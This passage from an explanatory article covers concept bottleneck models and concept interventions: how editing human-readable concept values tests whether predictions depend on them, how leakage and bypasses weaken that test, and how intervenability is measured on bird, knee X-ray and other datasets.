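# Concept intervention as a test of model intervenability: what it measures and why in-distribution interventions give little signal

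## Models that predict through human-readable concepts

A concept-based model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates properties that a person could check by looking, such as whether the bird has a red breast, and then predicts the species from those estimates. These properties are called concepts, and people can label their values. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species from pixels without first estimating concepts, and its intermediate values have no agreed meaning. In a concept-based model, a person can read the concept estimates, overwrite one while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the predicted species changes. Researchers call this edit a concept intervention and use it to repair mistakes and to test whether the prediction depends on the concepts at all, a property called intervenability.

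Researchers built systems of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form. It introduced a simple way to convert an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the labelled value of its concept. People need to supply concept labels only for the training data. When Koh and colleagues instead looked for concepts inside an ordinary network after training, the concepts they recovered from bird photographs were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for concepts read directly from a converted network.

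The standard test dataset for these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). The technical report *CUB 200 2011* describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups such as belly colour. Koh and colleagues cut the attributes to 112 and replaced the noisy individual annotations with a majority vote within each species. As a result, every bird of a species has the same concept values in the training data, regardless of what its photograph shows.

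### From pixels to concept values to a label

A toy version of the bird classifier with four species and three concepts is enough to show the mechanism. Each concept is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and the values describe adult males.

| Species | Red breast | Black wings | White belly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose-breasted grosbeak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 0 | 0 |
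| American crow | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the input is a photograph of a scarlet tanager. The first part of the model, the concept encoder, turns the pixels into three numbers, say 0.83 for "red breast", 0.91 for "black wings" and 0.12 for "white belly". Each number estimates the probability that the concept is present. The encoder is usually a large image network, and it performs most of the model's computation.

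The second part, the label predictor, predicts the species from those three numbers. For birds it is typically a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the weights for "scarlet tanager" are 2, 2 and −2 and the constant is zero, the species scores 2 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.91 − 2 × 0.12 = 3.24. The other species have their own weights, which might give the crow a score of 1.92, the grosbeak 1.72 and the summer tanager 1.60. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the scarlet tanager gets the highest, at about 60%.

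The encoder is a function g, the label predictor is a function f, and the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). All the information f receives about the photograph passes through the three numbers that g outputs, which is why Koh and colleagues called the design a bottleneck.

The value 0.83 is a soft value. Many models pass soft values on unchanged, or pass on the unbounded score that the probability is computed from (about 1.6 here). Others round at 0.5 and pass on hard values. In this example the hard values are 1, 1 and 0, which match the scarlet tanager's row exactly and raise its probability to about 71%. The choice between soft and hard values matters a good deal, because a soft value can carry more information than a yes or a no.

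### Training the two parts

Each training example has an input, its labelled concept values and its task label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and the label predictor on these examples.

Under independent training, the encoder learns to predict the labelled concepts from photographs, while the label predictor separately learns to predict species from the true concept values, like those in the table above. The two are connected only at test time, when the label predictor receives the encoder's predictions, such as 0.83 for a concept that was always 0 or 1 in its training data.

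Sequential training removes that mismatch. The encoder learns the same way as before, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's actual outputs, so it can adapt to the encoder's typical errors.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single sum:

label loss + λ × concept loss

Each loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and λ is a positive number that the developer picks. A large λ prioritizes accurate concepts, and in the limit the result is the same as sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a middle layer of unusual size. Between these extremes, the encoder can shift its concept values away from the best estimate of the concept if that helps predict the species.

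The choice of training method affects accuracy. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. However, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) note in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a label predictor trained on predicted probabilities predicts labels better than one trained on the true concepts, but the concept predictions get worse.

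### Incomplete concept sets and the designs that answer them

Without "white belly", the toy classifier gives the scarlet tanager and the rose-breasted grosbeak the same concept values, 1 and 1, so no label predictor can separate them on hard values alone, however good the encoder is. The concept set is now incomplete, meaning that it no longer contains all the information needed to predict the label. In information-theoretic terms, a set is complete when the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known, written I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X is the input and C is the concepts.

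The 112 concepts in CUB are complete by construction, because the majority vote gives each species a fixed profile. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues, however, that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. It adds that generating concepts automatically does not remove the problem, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

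The model described so far is the plain concept bottleneck model, whose label predictor receives one number per concept. Researchers developed two later designs largely because this model loses accuracy when concepts are missing.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number with a vector, a short list of numbers. For every concept their model computes two vectors from the photograph, an "active" one for the case that the concept is present and an "inactive" one for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and it mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

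concept vector = p × active vector + (1 − p) × inactive vector

If the active vector for "red breast" is (0.9, 0.3), the inactive vector is (−0.4, 0.7) and p is 0.83, the label predictor receives 0.83 × (0.9, 0.3) + 0.17 × (−0.4, 0.7), or about (0.68, 0.37). Real models use longer vectors, often with 16 numbers. At that length, 112 concepts give the label predictor 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

Both vectors depend on the input. Images of a tanager and a grosbeak can each get a probability of 0.83 for "red breast" and still produce different active vectors. The difference may carry information about the belly that the label predictor can use, even though the model has no concept for the belly. Nothing in the design restricts the "red breast" vectors to encoding whether the breast is red.

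The hybrid model keeps one number per labelled concept and adds unlabelled channels that the encoder computes from the input. The label predictor receives both. Residual models also add a second path from the input, which extends or adjusts what the concepts provide. Developers hope that the extra channels will capture the missing concepts and that each labelled number will represent only its own concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this on artificial data with one concept withheld and one free channel to hold it. The free channel did not consistently match the withheld concept across training runs, and it sometimes carried information about the labelled concepts instead.

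On the bird data, the plain model loses much more accuracy than the concept embedding model when most of the concepts are removed. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) built CUB-Incomplete by randomly keeping 7 of the 28 concept groups, among them breast colour and bill shape, which left 22 concepts for 200 species. The plain model classified 56.5% of the test photographs correctly and the concept embedding model 74.4%. Part of that gap was already there with the full set of concepts, where the embedding model led by 76.7% to 71.0%. The lead grew from about 6 points to 18 because the plain model's accuracy fell by 14.5 points and the embedding model's by only 2.3. The hybrid model scored 72.1% on the reduced set. An ordinary network without any concepts scored 71.4%, so using concepts did not reduce accuracy in either the embedding model or the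 hybrid.

### Leakage and bypasses

The later designs have only 22 concepts, so they must be getting information about the species from somewhere else. This is called leakage, meaning that a concept representation (the number or vector that stands for the concept inside the model) contains information that the true concept value does not.

Leakage can occur even when each concept is a single number and the model has no additional channels. In the toy classifier without "white belly", the encoder might tend to output 0.95 for a tanager's red breast and 0.75 for a grosbeak's smaller red patch. Both values mean "yes", but a label predictor trained on soft values can still learn that 0.75 goes with grosbeaks, and so separate two species whose true concept values are identical.

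Mahinpei and colleagues showed the effect in an extreme case. They removed every four and every five from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values carried no information. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's soft outputs, which are probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that this distance varies with the shape of the digit even when the answer is always no. Training was sequential, so the encoder learned its concepts without exposure to the odd-or-even task. Leakage can therefore occur without joint training, although joint training gives the encoder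 a direct incentive to produce it.

Rounding to hard values removes only this route. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together encode a surprising amount about the input.

More formal definitions of leakage compare amounts of information. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's representation carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does, from inter-concept leakage, where it carries more information about another concept than the true value does. In the digit experiment, all the label information in the concept representations was task leakage, because the true values carried none. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that a component that predicts a concept need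 not encode only that concept. Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a defect or is necessary when the concept set is incomplete.

A bypass is a narrower concept, a route other than the concept values by which information from the input reaches the label predictor. The additional channels of a hybrid model are a bypass. So are the vectors of a concept embedding model, since the active and inactive vectors change with the photograph even when the probability that mixes them stays the same. A plain model has no bypass, so any leakage must occur through the concept values themselves. Koh and colleagues had already considered a direct channel from input to label as a remedy for missing concepts, but warned that it might also carry information about the concepts the model does have.

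### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

All the accuracy figures above come from test photographs drawn from the same source as the training photographs, which makes them in-distribution inputs. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the training data, and researchers often produce them on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues added black and white specks to the CUB test images, and in other experiments blurred or shrank the inputs. A person can often still see a red breast under moderate noise of this kind, even when the encoder's estimates become unreliable.

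The shift can also be in the background alone. To make the TravelingBirds dataset, Koh and colleagues cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. Each species appears in one type of place during training and a different type at test time. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appear on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time, with the same plumage and the same true concept values.

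## How a concept value is edited and what stays fixed

A concept intervention runs the encoder once and the label predictor twice. After the model predicts a label, the tester overwrites one or more concept values, leaves the rest as the encoder computed them, and reruns only the label predictor. Any difference between the two labels comes from the edit, since nothing else has changed.

For the scarlet tanager's photograph, the toy classifier's concept values were 0.83, 0.91 and 0.12, and it predicted a tanager with a probability of about 60%. A wrong-value edit sets the first value, "red breast", to 0, so the label predictor receives 0, 0.91 and 0.12. The tanager's score drops from 3.24 to 1.58. If the crow has weights of −2, 2 and −2 and a constant of 2, its score rises from 1.92 to 3.58, and the model predicts a crow with a probability of about 84%, which is a counterfactual prediction.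 A correction, which sets "red breast" to its true value of 1, raises the tanager's probability to about 65% and leaves the label unchanged.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines corrections for any set S of concepts. The edited list of concept values has the true value for each concept in S and the encoder's value for every other concept. The new prediction is f(edited list, z), where z is any extra channels, left unchanged. A wrong-value edit works the same way but uses a false value instead of the true one. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) splits the tester's decision into a policy, which picks the concepts, and a strategy, which sets their new values.

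The procedure works only if the label predictor receives the concept values. Some networks predict the concepts and the label side by side from shared layers, and Koh and colleagues point out that overwriting a concept in such a network does not change the label. In an ordinary network, one must also locate the concept in the network's internal values.

### What the edit replaces in each design

The simplest case is a plain concept bottleneck model whose label predictor receives probabilities or hard values. The edit replaces the concept's predicted value with 0 or 1.

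Many plain models pass on a logit, the unbounded score behind the probability, instead of the probability itself. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit, so the tester has to pick a finite number to mean "yes". For bird models of this kind, Koh and colleagues took the logits that the encoder produced for each concept across the training data and used the 95th percentile for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

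They called this choice ad hoc and suspected that it weakened their corrections. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor received probabilities instead of logits. Corrections worked better in that model, but its species error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version. So how well a model responds to edits depends partly on which number the tester writes in, even when the concept and its intended value are the same.

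In a concept embedding model, a probability p mixes a concept's active and inactive vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues edit the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. In the earlier example, setting p to 1 replaces the mixture of about (0.68, 0.37) with the active vector (0.9, 0.3), and setting p to 0 gives the inactive vector (−0.4, 0.7). The model still computes both vectors from the photograph, so the same edit on a photograph of a grosbeak might give a different vector, such as (0.7, 0.5). Anything the chosen vector contains about the belly or the background still reaches the label predictor.

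In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) use a variant of the concept embedding model that learns two constant vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Training pulls the ordinary, input-dependent vectors towards these constants. An edit replaces the whole vector that the encoder computed for a concept with the relevant constant. If "red breast" is set to "present", every photograph has the same vector for that concept, but the vectors of the unedited concepts still vary with the input.

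In a hybrid model, the edit replaces the concept's number and leaves the unlabelled channels unchanged. If one of those channels encodes how red the plumage is, setting "red breast" to 0 does not remove that information, and the model may still predict a tanager. Koh and colleagues gave this as the reason a single concept cannot be edited in isolation in a model with such side channels.

| Design | What the edit replaces | What keeps its original value | Does the new value depend on the photograph? |
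|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | One number | The other concept values | No |
| Concept embedding model | The mixing probability, and so the vector passed on | The other concepts' vectors, and both candidate vectors of the edited concept | Yes |
| V-CEM | The whole vector | The other concepts' vectors | No |
| Hybrid model | One number | The other concept values and the unlabelled channels | No, but the channels do |

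### What "other factors fixed" means

De Santis and colleagues describe the test as checking whether predictions change when concept predictions change "while keeping other factors constant". Those factors are the input, the other concepts and any bypass. In a plain model, once the other concept values are fixed, only the edited number changes in what the label predictor receives. In a hybrid model, the label predictor also receives the same information about the photograph through the unlabelled channels as before the edit. In a concept embedding model, the fixed input also determines which vector the edit inserts, so "set red breast to 1" makes a slightly different change for every photograph.

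The test therefore measures a direct effect. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a new way of teaching mathematics, which might raise exam scores both directly and by making students more confident. Comparing exam scores at a fixed level of confidence isolates the direct effect. Similarly, a concept intervention changes "red breast" while holding the other concepts fixed, and the direct effect is the resulting change in the species score.

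In a plain bottleneck, the direct effect of editing a concept is also its whole effect. The encoder computes all the concepts in parallel from the image, none of them feeds into another, and each is what *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) calls a direct parent of the output. Overwriting one concept can therefore change the label only through that concept's direct connection to the output.

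These interventions test only the model's own computation. The toy model predicts a crow once "red breast" is set to 0, but a tanager whose breast had been dyed black would still be a tanager. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction with a hypothetical medical case in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis, yet a model may still predict arthritis from swelling, and correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve its prediction. An intervention that changes the label shows that the label predictor uses the concept, but the concept may have no causal influence on the real outcome.

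Editing the input is a different test from editing a concept value. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) calls a change to the predicted concept "confirmation" and a change to the raw input "manipulation". In its example of manipulation, the concept detector misses some dots in a skin image, and the user digitally enhances them until the detector picks them up.

Manipulation requires running the encoder again, and its outputs may change in ways the tester did not intend. If someone recolours the tanager's breast in the photograph, the estimate for "red breast" might barely move, while the estimate for "black wings" might shift because the encoder had been using overall body colour. In a hybrid model, the unlabelled channels would change too. If the label then changes, any of these shifts could be the cause. Manipulation tests the encoder, which a concept edit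 never does, but it cannot show on its own which concept the label depended on.

### Editing concepts in groups

For many concepts, changing one makes little sense without changing another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a black, medium-sized bird with a black beak as a crow. If the bird's size changes to large and all other concepts stay the same, the label may change to raven. When "medium" and "large" are separate yes-or-no concepts, this change takes two edits, because setting only "large" to 1 would describe a bird that is both medium and large.

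Koh and colleagues therefore edited the CUB concepts in groups. They assumed that a person would name the wing's colour rather than answer a yes-or-no question about each possible colour, so one answer sets all the wing-colour concepts. They took the groups in random order and replaced a value only if the relevant part of the bird was visible in the photograph. For knee x-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs, they corrected one concept at a time, keeping the earlier corrections, in a fixed order chosen using separate data.

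An "intervention" in one experiment can therefore be a much larger change than in another. Correcting one group in CUB sets four values on average. The count also depends on how finely a property is divided. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of fictional robots in which foot shape can be a single yes-or-no concept or ten separate subtypes. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that choosing concepts well could cut the task error to less than a tenth of the baseline's for the same number of interventions, but this advantage varied considerably with the granularity of the edits. Comparing how much two models improve after five interventions means little unless both experiments used the same unit.

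### The cost of holding related concepts fixed

Groups deal with concepts that describe the same property, but not with separate properties that tend to occur together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose primary colour the model wrongly predicts is not yellow. Yellow warblers are yellow all over, so a person who learned that the bird's primary colour was yellow would also expect a yellow crown. When a user corrects the primary colour, however, a plain model does not change its estimate for the crown.

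The label predictor then receives a description of a yellow bird without a yellow crown, which may match nothing in its training data. Each CUB species has a single fixed profile, so a label predictor trained on the true values has seen at most 200 different combinations of the 112 concepts. Editing one value can easily produce a combination outside that set. The label predictor still returns a species, but it had no training example of the right answer for that combination. A test that changes one concept at a time gives precise information about that concept, but its inputs can be unrealistic and sometimes damage the prediction.

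Sequential and joint training add a second mismatch, because the true values an edit inserts follow a different distribution from the predictions used in training. One remedy is to include edits in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do this with RandInt, which randomly replaces predicted concept probabilities with true values. Their setting replaced about a quarter of the concept values in each training example, so the label predictor learned from both partly corrected and unedited lists of concept values.

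### Models that pass a correction on

Other researchers changed the model so that correcting one concept updates the related ones. Havasi and colleagues' model predicts concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts before it. It uses repeated weighted sampling to estimate how an edit should affect the remaining concepts (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). The sampling and the sequential structure make this slow.

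The stochastic bottleneck of Vandenhirtz and colleagues replaces the sequence with a single formula. For each photograph, the encoder predicts an average logit for every concept, together with a covariance for every pair, which measures how strongly their logits vary together. When a user edits concept i, every other concept j moves in proportion:

new average for j = old average for j + (covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × (edited logit of i − old average for i)

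Suppose the warbler's "yellow primary colour" has an average logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and "yellow crown" has one of −0.5 (38%). The first logit has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two is 0.6. A user confirms that the bird is yellow, and the model raises the first logit by 4, from −1 to 3. The crown's logit then rises by (0.6 / 1) × 4 = 2.4, to 1.9, and its probability rises to 87%.

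Propagation makes the edited logit harder to choose. If the encoder had predicted a logit of 3.5 for a yellow primary colour and the 95th percentile was 3, the percentile rule would shift the logit by −0.5. Confirming that the bird is yellow would then lower the estimate for a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by requiring the edited logit to move in the direction of the user's answer. They also limit how far it can move so that it does not outweigh what the encoder inferred from the image.

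Covariance works in both directions, so confirming the crown would also raise the estimate for the primary colour. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges the concepts in a causal graph instead, so an edit changes only the concepts downstream of the edited one, not those merely correlated with it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance formula to the unlabelled channels. A correction to "red breast" can then update the channel that encodes red plumage, which an ordinary hybrid model would leave unchanged.

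In all of these models the edit has a total effect that can differ from its direct effect. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) sets out the standard decomposition, in which the total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect part. For a concept edit:

total change = change from the edited concept alone + further change once the other concepts have followed

In the toy classifier, setting only "red breast" to 0 raised the crow's score from 1.92 to 3.58, a direct effect of 1.66. In a stochastic version, the edit might also raise "black wings" from 0.91 to 0.97, because the only species in the table without a red breast has black wings. The crow's score would then be 3.70, a total effect of 1.78, of which 0.12 is indirect.

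The whole effect can also be indirect. If the label predictor gave "yellow primary colour" a weight of zero, correcting it could still change the predicted species by changing the predicted crown concept. A changed label in a propagating model is therefore weaker evidence that the label predictor uses the edited concept, but it is a better guide to how much a user gains from supplying one fact.

To test how much propagation can add by itself, Hoffmann and colleagues froze a trained plain model and trained only an additional module that predicts the covariances. On CUB, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises species accuracy over a series of corrections rose from 0.955 to 0.968. Part of that gain may come from a better start, since accuracy before any correction was also a percentage point higher. The label predictor was the same in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show that it relied more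 on the concepts. Switching the module off restores the plain model's predictions exactly, so a tester can measure the direct effect and the total effect on the same network.

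## Intervenability: whether predictions change and whether they improve

To judge a whole model, a tester repeats a concept intervention across a test set and summarizes the predicted labels from before and after each edit as a number or a curve. Researchers use several such measures and call most of them "intervenability". Some show how often predictions change and others show whether they improve, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

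### Counting changes and counting gains

The simplest measure is the share of predictions that change:

responsiveness = number of inputs whose predicted label changes ÷ number of inputs

Measuring whether predictions change requires no task labels, and it works both for edits that correct concept values and for edits that make them wrong. *ReCBM* (2026) uses a narrower version, which takes test examples that the model classifies correctly, reverses the predicted values of K concepts, and reports the fraction of examples whose label changes to one particular other class. Its model also attaches an uncertainty to each concept, so the experiment makes the same edits twice, marked once as reliable and once as unreliable. The intended result is a high rate for the reliable edits and a low rate for the unreliable ones, since a developer doesn't always want a strong response.

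The accuracy gain takes the direction of each change into account:

accuracy gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy before corrections

The change in accuracy after an intervention equals the share of inputs that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Suppose a tester makes the same corrections in three models on the same 100 images.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Responsiveness | Accuracy gain |
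|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12% | 8 points |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12% | 0 points |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 points |

Neither accuracy gain nor responsiveness is enough alone. B and C have the same accuracy gain, although B's label predictor clearly responds to the edited concepts and C's shows no sign of responding. A and B have the same responsiveness, but only A is worth correcting. With 200 bird species, a prediction can also change from one wrong species to another, which raises responsiveness but leaves the accuracy gain unchanged.

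The same problem comes up outside concept-based models. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tests classifiers on pairs made of a harmful sample and a minimally edited harmless one. Its flip rate is the share of pairs for which the two predictions differ, and its correct flip rate is the share for which both are right. The difference between the two rates is the share of pairs that the classifier flips the wrong way. The paper reports both rates because a crude surface cue can inflate the flip rate, and the correct flip rate is zero both for a classifier that never flips and for one that always flips the wrong way.

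### The intervention curve

Testers usually correct several concepts, one after another. The intervention curve plots aₖ, the accuracy after k corrections, starting from a₀, the accuracy before any correction. The area under the curve, divided by the number of corrections, is its average height. *TRACE* (2026), a concept-based model that assesses from 3D scans how a brain tumour responds to treatment, uses a simple version of this summary, averaging the model's score after one, two, and so on up to eight corrections.

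The area also depends on where the curve starts. A model whose accuracy climbs in a straight line from 60% to 90% has an average height of 75%, which is lower than that of a model that stays at 76% however many concepts the tester corrects. Espinosa Zarlenga takes a larger area as a sign of higher intervenability when he compares a hybrid model with an independently trained plain model on a version of CUB with 22 concepts. Before any correction, the hybrid already classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly and the plain model 47.6%, so a good part of the difference in area may come from that initial lead. Subtracting a₀ from the average height removes the lead, but it also favours models that start with more mistakes to fix.

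A further definition concerns the shape of the curve. Under this definition a model is intervenable if accuracy rises with each further correction:

a₀ < a₁ < a₂ < … < aₖ

Espinosa Zarlenga defines intervenability in roughly this way, by whether accuracy increases as a user corrects more concepts, and he counts accuracy curves that fail to rise as a loss of intervenability. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) train models to keep less information about the input in the concept values. They claim that the benefits for interventions on these models include predictability as well as strength.

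A model's accuracy can fall after some corrections even when every average looks good. Suppose one model's accuracy goes 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% over three corrections, and another's goes 70%, 64%, 91%, 85%. The two models have the same starting accuracy, final accuracy and area under the curve. A user who can make only one correction should avoid the second model, because that correction lowers its accuracy to 64%.

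The metric on the vertical axis also varies. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* averages accuracy over the task label and all the concepts, so a correction that spreads to other concepts improves the score even if the predicted label stays the same. Bounded intervenability is a separate requirement for corrupted inputs.

### The expected fall in loss

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote intervention effectiveness as a single formula. With f as the label predictor and g as the concept encoder, it reads:

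intervenability = average of [ L( f(g(x)), y ) − L( f(c′), y ) ]

L is the label loss, such as the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The first term is the loss without an edit, and the second is the loss after the tester has replaced the predicted concept values with c′. The average is over the test examples and over edited values c′ drawn from a distribution π, which describes how the tester chooses which concepts to edit and what values to give them. π may depend on the input, the predicted concepts, the true concepts or even the label. If the tester sets a random subset of concepts to their true values, the formula describes the usual correction experiment. A positive result means that the edits reduce the loss on average.

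Loss can change when accuracy does not. In the toy classifier, correcting "red breast" raised the scarlet tanager's probability from about 60% to about 65%. The predicted label was correct before and after, so the accuracy gain is zero, but the cross-entropy falls by about 0.08. Model C in the table could therefore have positive intervenability under this definition without changing any predicted labels.

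The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose the probability of the true label rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in each of model A's ten improvements, falls from 0.6 to 0.01 in each of its two new errors, and stays the same in the other 88 images. The ten improvements reduce the total loss by about 4.1, and the two errors add about 8.2. Averaged over the 100 images, intervenability is −0.04, although accuracy has gone up by 8 points. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, which may be appropriate for a medical model but unimportant for a bird guide.

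Because π is open, the formula also covers edits that are meant to do damage. Laguna and colleagues use this to connect it with an older way of measuring how much a model depends on one of its inputs, called model reliance:

model reliance = expected loss under noise ÷ expected loss without noise

The noise has to make the chosen input uninformative about the label. Permutation-based variable importance does this by shuffling one column of the data. For a concept-based model, a tester would give each photograph the "red breast" value of some other photograph and leave everything else unchanged. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reliance on "red breast" is the ratio 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The intervenability formula instead subtracts the loss after the edit from the loss before it, which gives −0.3.

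Here a strongly negative value is evidence that the model uses the concept, but under corrections a negative value means that the edits do harm, so how to interpret the score depends on π. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by separately measuring the gain under correct values and the loss under incorrect ones. It expects both to be small in a model that bypasses its concepts.

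### The knee X-ray and bird experiments

These measures all go back to the experiments of Koh and colleagues, who plotted task error against the number of corrected concepts. Their knee data contained 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and they measured its error as a root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance from the true grade that gives extra weight to large misses. They corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that improved the severity prediction most when corrected alone. On the test data, correcting the first two concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

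Corrections also helped with the birds, but the error didn't fall much until several concept groups had been corrected. Koh and colleagues note that, because the order was random, many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph. They call the bird results optimistic, because their simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same concept values.

Without corrections, the independently trained knee model had a slightly higher RMSE (0.435) than the sequential and joint models (0.418 each), but it had the lowest with all ten concepts corrected. It improved the most because only its label predictor had trained on true concept values, the kind that a correction inserts. Shin and colleagues later found that corrections on the bird data also generally worked best after independent training.

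To find out what makes corrections work, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01). Its concept values matched the true concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values made the severity prediction slightly worse, because the label predictor had been trained on values that meant something else.

The other comparison changed the label predictor, which was a small three-layer network in the knee models. Replacing it with a single linear layer left task accuracy and concept accuracy before any correction about the same, but corrections helped less. In the independent and sequential models, the encoder learns its concepts without the label predictor, so the swap did not change the concept predictions, and the weaker response must come from the label predictor. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped less. Severity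 may depend on combinations of findings. A linear layer can only add up separate contributions, so it would benefit less from perfect concept values.

This comparison is the main evidence that a concept intervention measures something that accuracy does not. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would have no reason to prefer one knee model to the other. However, the comparison covers only one change to one kind of model on one dataset, so it shows that accuracy can fail to predict how a model responds to corrections, but not how often. The bird models add some support, since the joint model with probabilities responded better to corrections than the more accurate one with logits.

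### Editing a network that has no concept layer

All of these experiments need a label predictor that receives concept values, which an ordinary network does not have. Laguna and colleagues found a way to run the test on an ordinary network without changing its architecture. They split the network at an intermediate layer, so that the first part turns an input into a list of numbers z, the network's internal representation, and the second part turns z into a label. The tester needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

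The first step is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concepts from z. The network itself does not change. The second step is to look for a new representation z′ that the probe reads as having the desired concept values c′ and that is still close to the original. In practice this means minimising a sum:

λ × concept loss of the probe on z′ + distance between z and z′

The weight λ (unrelated to the λ of joint training) controls how far z′ can move, in Euclidean distance, to satisfy the probe. In the third step, the part of the model after the cut runs again on z′ and outputs the new label.

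To illustrate the second step, suppose z has two numbers, (−0.5, 0), and the probe computes the logit for "red breast" as twice the first number plus the second. The logit is −1, a probability of 27%. The tester wants "yes" and chooses a target logit of 2, or 88%. Many values of z give that logit, and the closest to the original is (0.7, 0.6), since 2 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 2. The edit changes both numbers, although the tester asked to change only one concept.

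In one illustration, the network misclassifies a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter, and editing several concepts corrects the prediction. In another, it classifies the grizzly bear correctly, and editing concepts changes the prediction to polar bear.

The result depends on the probe. A direction in the representation can predict red breasts well without influencing the species prediction, and editing it will then change little. Laguna and colleagues warn that if the representation does not correlate with the concepts, or the probe predicts them badly, the edited representations are likely to be spurious and may harm the predictions. The rest of the representation also stays close to its original value and still affects the label, so in an ordinary network much of the information can bypass the concepts.

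They tried the method on several kinds of data, including an artificial dataset with 50,000 examples and 30 concepts, and Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs and 85 attributes. For the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, a language model proposed 143 concepts and an image-and-text model labelled them, so no person had to annotate anything. The hardest test used 54,276 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The network had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the 13 concepts were specific findings such as a fracture.

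Correcting concepts improved the ordinary network's predictions on the artificial data, the animal dataset and CIFAR-10, but not on the chest X-rays. When the artificial labels depended on the inputs only through the concepts, a plain bottleneck model gained considerably more from corrections than the ordinary network. When the concept set was incomplete, the ordinary network predicted better than the bottleneck model.

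### Training a network to respond to edits

The formula for intervenability is differentiable, so a developer can also use it as a training objective. Laguna and colleagues note that maximising it directly may make the network less accurate. The formula subtracts the loss after the edit from the loss before it, so one way to increase the difference is to make the unedited predictions worse. They therefore minimised only the loss after the edit. A more general version mixes the two losses:

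(1 − β) × loss without the edit + β × loss after the edit

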